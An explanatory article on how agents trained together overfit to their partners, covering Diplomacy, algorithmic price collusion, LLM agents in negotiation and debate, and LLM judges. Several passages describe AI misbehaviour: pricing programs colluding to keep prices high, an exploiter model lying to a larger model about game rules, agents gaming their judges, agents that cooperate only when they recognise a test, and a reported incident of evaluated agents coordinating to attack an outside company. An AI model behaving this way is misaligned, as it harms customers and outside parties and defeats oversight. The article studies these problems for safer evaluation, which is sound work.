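These seven-player tests included no people, so they don't show how DORA would do with human players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) continued this line of research with training that keeps an agent close to human play. It also notes that DORA did poorly with six human-like agents.

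The same method did much better in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after an adjustment for luck.

Game theory helps explain the difference. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees its share against any opponent, whoever that opponent trained with. That guarantee doesn't hold with seven players, because a policy can work very well with one set of allies and badly with another. Two-player DORA had a good record against strong human players, but it didn't reach a true equilibrium. An exploiter trained against it won 90.5% of their games, or 85.8% when DORA searched for additional moves during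 play. Go programs with good records against strong players have also been exploitable.

### Sellers who forget how to collude

Overfitting can also protect people outside the group of agents. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that two simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, much as a cartel punishes a member who undercuts it, and both gradually returned to the high price.

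Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, used a similar setup to test how such programs behave against an unfamiliar rival. Two programs act as sellers, and each chooses one of 20 prices every round after seeing both prices from the previous round. Each program learns by a method called Q-learning. It keeps a table that estimates future profit for every combination of the two previous prices and its own next price, which makes 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 entries. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and updates the estimates from the profits it earns.

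If it costs 1 to make each product, two competing sellers would charge about 1.47, while the price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.92. The researchers measure where the sellers end up between these outcomes with a collusion index:

M = (average profit − competitive profit) / (highest joint profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means the sellers earn what they would under ordinary competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a perfect cartel. After training together, the sellers scored between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on their costs. The researchers then froze the programs and paired sellers from different runs. Their score fell to about 0 on average, even when the sellers had the same costs as before.

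Sellers from different runs had developed incompatible conventions. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but respond differently to a price cut. Once a pair has settled, it visits only a few of the 400 possible combinations of previous prices, so responses to the other combinations can differ between runs. When the researchers paired a seller from one run with a seller from another, the two often ended up at prices neither had settled on in training.

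Eschenbaum and colleagues also paired sellers with rivals whose costs differed from those in training. The average loss was 72% by the formula Lanctot and colleagues used in laser tag. This was smaller than the almost complete loss with equal costs, but it doesn't mean that collusion survived better, because the remaining profit went mainly to the seller with the lower costs.

#### When high prices survive

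If the programs kept learning after the change of rival, they eventually restored fairly high prices. But this took a long time, and the original training had taken more than 2 million rounds on average. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need about 228 years to complete 2 million rounds, and one that changed them every minute would need nearly four years. How soon high prices return therefore depends on how fast a program learns and how often it can change prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that programs using neural networks sometimes learned to collude faster than programs using Q-learning.

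The researchers also found that high prices could persist without further learning if each seller saw only its own previous price, which reduced its table to 400 entries. Sellers with higher costs still learned to keep prices high, and did about as well with unfamiliar rivals as with the ones they had trained with. With less information, they could no longer learn responses tailored to one rival's behaviour.

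This collusion isn't fully self-enforcing, because a seller that can't see its rival's price can't punish a price cut, so a rival that learned to undercut it would profit. The collusion survives a switch to a new partner from the same kind of training, but not to one that has learned to exploit it. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore worry less about programs that independently learn to collude than about firms that coordinate the design of their programs in advance.

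A held-out test could even help firms keep prices high. If a firm tries several pricing programs with unfamiliar sellers and keeps the one that earns the most, it may well choose the program that is best at sustaining high prices with sellers it hasn't encountered before. The test would correctly measure how well the program generalises, but customers would pay more as a result.

#### Whether it was collusion to begin with

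Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the re-pairing test with frozen programs and found that re-pairing reduced coordination by 80%. They also question whether the original programs had learned to enforce high prices. In their analysis, the apparent punishment deters only a price cut that no profit-maximising seller would choose. Other cuts would be profitable, but the programs never try them.

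Their explanation resembles the case of the agent that always cooperates and trains only with other cooperators, so its training never shows how it would act with a defector. Prices are high in both accounts, but the way to lower them may differ. A new competitor has to survive punishment if the sellers punish price cuts, but if they have just never tried a profitable cut, one program that tries it could bring prices down.

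*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on whether people hand pricing over to a program, still justifies self-play training by saying it produces strategies that work well against many opponents. The re-pairing results contradict that claim for the standard pricing game. The experiment doesn't depend entirely on the claim, though, because firms could also program a collusive strategy directly.

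None of these results comes from a real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), an overview of the research, finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The re-pairing tests show that high prices in one simulated pair are weak evidence of high prices elsewhere, but not that the programs firms use are harmless.

### When self-play was enough

Agents trained through self-play don't always fail when they meet unfamiliar agents. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes driving policies that learned entirely through self-play in simulation and then did well on external benchmarks. This is close to what the Melting Pot team hoped unrestricted training could achieve.

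Variation in training may explain much of this success. If the roads and traffic keep changing, many habits that work only at one junction or with one kind of driver stop helping. Driving may also require fewer arbitrary agreements than Hanabi or Diplomacy, because road markings and traffic rules already establish where to drive and who should give way.

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested a similar idea for Overcooked. They had trained a separate agent for each kitchen, and thought that one agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. In 2025, Jha and colleagues tried this using only self-play. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents Jha's team trained coordinated well with new people in new kitchens.

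This is strong evidence against the view that self-play is bound to fail with people. But varying the surroundings doesn't remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues tested Jha and colleagues' method in a simple game where two players must meet at one of two goals. The agents coped well with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both the goal positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as the cross-environment co-play agents.

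Moving the goals can't prevent agents from forming a convention such as always meeting at the goal further north. Zhang and colleagues found similar differences in Overcooked, where some of their self-play agents preferred to walk clockwise around the ring-shaped kitchen and others anticlockwise, although all had trained in many kitchens. By one measure, their choices differed from one another about as much as those of agents trained in a single kitchen.

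A driving benchmark also tests only the kinds of interaction it contains. If the other cars follow recorded routes, they won't brake for the agent. Such a test can expose a policy that relies on everyone else giving way, but it can't show whether human drivers would start to take advantage of a car that always gives way. If the other cars do react, the result depends on how well their designers modelled real drivers.

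Results from two-player Diplomacy and simulated driving suggest that developers needn't avoid self-play on principle. They can start with self-play under varied training conditions, then add more partners or human data if tests with unfamiliar players show a problem. This saves work in games such as two-player Diplomacy, where agents beat top players without human data.

### What each test could have shown

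Some of these failures would have been cheap to find, while others depended on how people or rivals behaved over time:

| Case | What a held-out test could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play cooks | A model of human play showed that training with human data helped | How far people would adapt to the agent or obstruct it |
| Fictitious and cross-environment co-play | Held-out agents picked the method that did best with people | Which partner people would prefer, and how they would work together over weeks |
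| Seven-player Diplomacy | A second training run exposed incompatible ways of playing | How the agent would do with real people |
| Two-player Diplomacy | Strong human opponents showed that the agent played at a very high level | How easily a trained exploiter could beat it |
| Pricing programs | Re-pairing frozen sellers showed that high prices depended on familiar rivals | Whether prices would rise again as the programs kept learning |
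| Self-play driving | Outside benchmarks showed that the policies could handle the traffic in those tests | How human drivers would change their habits around such cars |

For Diplomacy and pricing, the developers could have found the agents' dependence on their training partners without any data from people or markets. In the cooking game, cross-play can reveal conflicting routes through a kitchen, but it may miss a habit that every run shares, such as ignoring the second pot. Testing with a model of human play can reveal that habit if the model uses both pots, but it can't show that some people will stand in front of an agent just to see what happens.

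## Language-model agents trained together

Most of the agents described so far started as random networks and learned only from one kind of game. Developers now use similar training on language models that debate an answer, bargain or share a task. These models have already learned from much of the same text. This shared background gives models that haven't trained together something to coordinate on, but it also makes a really unfamiliar partner harder to find.

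### How the training works

A language model's actions are the texts it writes, such as a message, an offer or a final answer. Its co-players read them and respond. One common training method, GRPO, works like this:

1. The models play the same game or attempt the same problem several times, with some randomness in what they write.
2. A program or another model gives each outcome a reward.
3. The trainer compares each reward with the average for that group of attempts.
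4. The trainer adjusts the models so that they become more likely to write what they wrote in the better attempts.

If attempt k earned the reward rₖ, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on its advantage:

Aₖ = (rₖ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four attempts receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four receive the same reward, the models learn nothing from them.

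The developer must also decide whether the agents share their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One model can play every role, but *IB-RL* (2026) points out that a learning step for one role then changes how the model behaves in another. A model that learns to bluff as a seller may start bluffing as a buyer too. Separate weights avoid this but take up more memory. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use less memory by training only a small add-on to each model. This also lets them store many earlier versions of an agent to use as opponents.

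Each agent can receive its own reward or the whole team's, and its partners can learn alongside it or stay frozen. In *Large Language Models over Networks*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which a model trained with a frozen partner learned to act independently. They conclude that real cooperation requires training all the agents together. But they add that such training assumes a fixed team, and they call for methods that teach agents to cooperate with partners they have never trained with.

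### A common language and common ancestors

Language models don't have to invent a private code, since "cat" already means the same thing to all of them. But many situations require a convention that the language doesn't supply. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), using models they only prompted and didn't train together.

In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If they have agreed what the light means, they score 10. If they haven't, Bob's guess scores 0 on average, so strangers should remove the wall and score 5.

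Most of the models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "cat" as the natural meaning of "on", while GPT-5.2 chose "dog". Gemini had noted that there was no real reason to prefer either. Other agents, which wrote programs to play the game, often relied on alphabetical order, but that depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

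More capable models weren't reliably better at this. Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light whichever animal it saw. The researchers then told the models to avoid arbitrary conventions, an instruction that developers could agree on in advance. The models then consistently took the safe 5 points. But in games where players could have worked out a convention as they played, the same instruction made the models too cautious to try.

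A common language did help in another game, where the agents could match the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2. They all followed alphabetical order, matching A to 1 and C to 2, and scored almost perfectly with partners they had not trained with. Methods that ignore the meaning of labels would have led to a safer but lower reward.

Hanabi gives some further evidence that language models have fewer private conventions than agents trained from scratch. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini, which averaged 14.9 points with copies of itself, into teams of o4-mini, which averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between those averages, instead of collapsing as Hu and colleagues' self-play agents did. These models had also only been prompted, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary. Their scores also had less room to fall, because they scored far lower with copies of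 themselves than Hu and colleagues' agents did with their own partners.

Common ancestry causes the opposite problem, because partners with different names may make the same mistakes. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models before training. Exactly one model was right on 19% to 25% of problems when both came from the same starting model, and on 29% to 31% when they came from different families. After joint training, the most common answers of same-family pairs agreed on 79.8% of problems, compared with 68.4% for mixed pairs.

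Training a second copy of the same model from a new random seed therefore produces a more familiar partner than it seems. Changing the surrounding instructions doesn't fix this, and every entry in the Concordia contest ran on the same model. A more demanding test would include partners from several model families.

### Good alone, worse in pairs

A low score in a pair could also mean that a model is bad at working with anyone, including a copy of itself. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, measured this with 32 models, again without training them together. Each model had to find its way through a maze on a 6-by-6 grid in three ways:

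- alone, with the whole map
- alone, with two copies of the map that each hid about half the cells
- in conversation with a copy of itself, with each agent seeing only one of the two incomplete maps

The agents had to agree on every move and had up to 50 turns. If the shortest route takes *a* steps and the agents' last valid position is *b* steps from the goal, they score (*a* − *b*)/*a*. For example, a pair that stops two steps from the goal when the shortest route is eight steps scores 0.75.

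Working alone, half of the models solved the mazes almost perfectly with the whole map. About a third did significantly worse when the information was split between two maps, but nearly all the models did worse when paired with copies of themselves. Some failures had simple causes, as in one game where an agent gave coordinates as row and column and its copy read them as column and row. Since the two agents were identical, the drop can't be due to an unfamiliar partner. A tester who compared only solo scores with scores in pairs of different models would mistake this general weakness at working together for overfitting.

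When GPT-4.1-mini was paired with the stronger o3, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did, apparently because the second speaker imitated the first one's style. A fair test should therefore let the agent under test speak first in some games and second in others. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself than with the other, much like agents from separate training runs. These models are old, and newer ones may do better on mazes this small.

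Solo scores are also a poor guide to what a model adds to a mixed team. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, measured a model's contribution by how much the team's score fell when they removed it. In 12 of 15 comparisons, the drop had no significant relationship with how well the model did alone, and the other three correlations were weak. But the measure undervalues strong models with similar skills. If two members can solve the same problems, removing either one doesn't lower the team's score, even if removing both would lower it sharply.

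### Training towards greed

Piche and colleagues trained their agents together. In one of their games, two players divide ten coins over several rounds. Each player receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then each propose how many coins to take. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests.

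If both players always ask for all ten coins, each gets five. The player with the winning hand earns 50 points and the other earns 5, for an average of 27.5. If they tell the truth and let the player with the winning hand take everything, that player earns 100 and the other 0, for an average of 50. The winning hand changes from round to round, so both players gain from cooperating over time.

The researchers first rewarded each agent only for its own points. Models from several families became greedy in this game and in two others. In the coin game, they usually reported their hands truthfully but still asked for all the coins. When the researchers instead rewarded agents for the total score, the agents learned to cooperate and did well together, but greedy agents could exploit them.

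To train agents that return cooperation without being easy to exploit, they adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. It replaces the agent's own advantage A₁(t) for its action in round t with:

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over the earlier rounds k

A₂ is the other player's advantage, γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has been doing well lately, the sum is positive, so it learns to help the other player. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative, so it learns to withhold that help. The agent needs the other player's advantages only during training. These were the average points per round in the coin game, over eight training runs:

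| Agent | With its own kind | With a cooperator | With a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (own reward) | 27.5 | 50.6 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator (total reward) | 49.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Reciprocal (Advantage Alignment) | 41.6 | 44.9 | 26.2 |

The reciprocal agents coped well with greedy agents trained separately, but a held-out test could still rank them below the greedy agents. The greedy agent earns more than the reciprocal one with both cooperators and greedy agents, so it would come first in a test with any mixture of those partners.

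The ranking changes only if the test includes partners who retaliate. A greedy agent earns 30.0 with a reciprocal partner, while reciprocal agents earn 41.6 with each other. In a test with cooperators and reciprocal agents as partners, the reciprocal agent scores higher than the greedy one once more than about a third of the partners are reciprocal. This comparison slightly favours the reciprocal agent, because Piche and colleagues paired agents only within the same numbered run, so the 41.6 is a score with familiar partners rather than a cross-play score.

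The researchers also trained exploiters against frozen opponents. A small Qwen model learned to exploit the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to low reasoning effort. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. Another exploiter, trained the same way against a reciprocal agent, learned to cooperate because it couldn't earn more by being greedy.

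This is good evidence that the method works against opponents other than its training partners, but all the trained opponents were built on the same Qwen model. Two of the eight runs with Advantage Alignment produced greedy agents, and all three runs with a model from the Olmo family broke down. Without the extra term, agents still became greedy even when they trained against earlier versions of themselves.

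### Partners from other families

Feng and colleagues trained one model, Qwen 3.6 27B, in a team with three larger frozen models from other families. They rewarded it for the team's final answer, whether or not its own answer was right. They tried this on eight kinds of task with three methods of combining the models' work, including a debate in which each model revises its answer after reading the others'. The team's average score rose by 4.0 to 5.4 points, and in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and method, this training produced a better team than any of the alternatives.

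Training a model only to answer correctly on its own usually helped the team too, but not always. On one set of multilingual questions, it raised the model's own score by 6.2 points but lowered the team's by 3.6.

The model trained on the team's reward also did better on unfamiliar tasks. On a set of olympiad problems, it raised the team's score by 7.5 points, while models trained on their own answers lowered it by 20 and 25. All the reported changes on this set are multiples of 2.5 points, which is consistent with a set of 40 problems, so the gain might be only three problems. The model also helped under two new ways of combining answers. These results count against the view that a model trained with fixed partners learns only to act alone.

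However, the team members stayed the same in these tests. Feng and colleagues also replaced them with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, and the gain on a programming task was 8.0 points. But they retrained the model with these new partners first, so the result doesn't show that it can work with partners it hasn't trained with. They could test that by putting the model trained with the original three partners into the new team without retraining it.

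In *TeamTR* (2026), three Qwen2.5 models trained together for 20 stages before the researchers replaced the smallest with the larger Qwen3-8B. The team's score on a mathematics competition immediately fell by 18%, then recovered gradually with more training. Qwen3-8B was unlikely to be less able than the model it replaced, but it also had to learn how the team exchanged messages. The drop was smaller when the researchers prepared it for this beforehand, so some of the loss may come from an unfamiliar format rather than an unfamiliar partner.

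Other tests pair agents with a model from a different family without any retraining, as Qu and colleagues did with their Llama partner. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) measures how often agents trained through self-play win social games against GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models. Such win rates help compare training methods, but detecting overfitting also requires the agents' results against their training partners.

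### The judge as a co-player

Developers often use another language model to judge an agent's essays or negotiations, because an ordinary program can't easily grade these the way it can check a sum. The judge affects the agent's reward just as a co-player does, so the agent can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If the judge scores confident answers too highly, training will produce confident answers, whether or not they are right. If the judge is also learning, the two models can settle on standards that nobody else shares.

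Yang and colleagues studied such a pair using mathematics problems without an answer key. Each model answers every problem several times. Its most common answer becomes the key for the other model, which earns 1 point for each matching answer and 0 for the rest.

Yang and colleagues analyze a simplified version of this training in which the two models get a problem right with probabilities p and q. They prove that both models end up always giving the right answer if p + q is above 1, and always giving a wrong one if it is below 1. A model that grades itself ends up right only if its own probability of being right is above one half.

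For example, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the weaker model would become always wrong if it graded itself, but the stronger one corrects it. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the first model would become always right if it graded itself, but training with its partner leads it to a wrong answer. In both examples the two models end up agreeing and earning the full reward, so their training curves look equally good.

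Researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model with each as the other's judge, and compared them with models that graded themselves. By the end of training, the models that graded themselves scored about 22 points lower on MATH-500, a set of problems with known answers. They still matched their own most common answers, but those answers had become increasingly wrong.

Self-grading looks much less harmful in the paper's main comparison, where the gap is only 2 points for the Qwen model on the same problems. That comparison presumably uses copies saved before the collapse. If so, someone had to decide when to stop training, and the models' own rewards would have been a poor basis for that decision.

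The 22-point gap was visible only because MATH-500 has an answer key that neither model helped to write. Where no such key exists, the final judge should be a person or a model that played no part in training or in choosing between agents. A model from a different family than the training judge is preferable, since models from the same family may share weaknesses. Testers can also check whether the choice of judge matters. Davidson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract the agreed moves from each maze conversation, then repeated some of the grading with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found no significant bias towards any model.

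### Agents that recognise a test

Even with unfamiliar partners and an independent judge, an evaluation measures only how an agent behaves during the test. The agent can sometimes recognise a test from signs such as an invented company name or a suspiciously tidy problem. If an agent cooperated only when it recognised a test, and recognised nine tests out of ten, it would cheat in 10% of its test games but in nearly all its real ones.

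Models can often recognise tests. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the real test as the more likely test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 83% figure may well understate what current models can do.

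An agent that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but small changes in the information a model has about its situation can have large effects. In the game with the cat and the dog, GPT-5.2 paid to remove the wall about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, this fell to about 5%, although the two copies had no reliable convention to use instead. An agent that guesses that the other players are a tester's bots might change its play just as much.

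Testers can compare how an agent behaves in scenarios it recognises as tests with how it behaves in scenarios it takes for real use. They can also make tests more realistic by using real documents and ordinary tasks, and keep checking the agent's behaviour after release.

### Harm before the final test

Even a perfect final test of how agents treat strangers also comes too late to prevent harm that the agents do during training or evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation coordinated with one another and attacked an outside company, according to August reports from OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

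Harm can begin before there is a model to test. Piche and colleagues mention automated programs that competed to collect training data from small websites where programmers share code. Together the programs sent so many requests that some of the sites went down, although nobody intended an attack.

Preventing such harm requires controls during training and evaluation, such as isolating the agents from outside systems, limiting what they can do and having someone ready to stop them. These controls can make tests less realistic. An agent without access to the internet, real accounts or real people may detect that it is in a test, but if it has that access, its mistakes can affect people outside the test. Testers can make isolated tests more realistic by building convincing copies of outside systems, but they still have to keep the agents from reaching the real ones.
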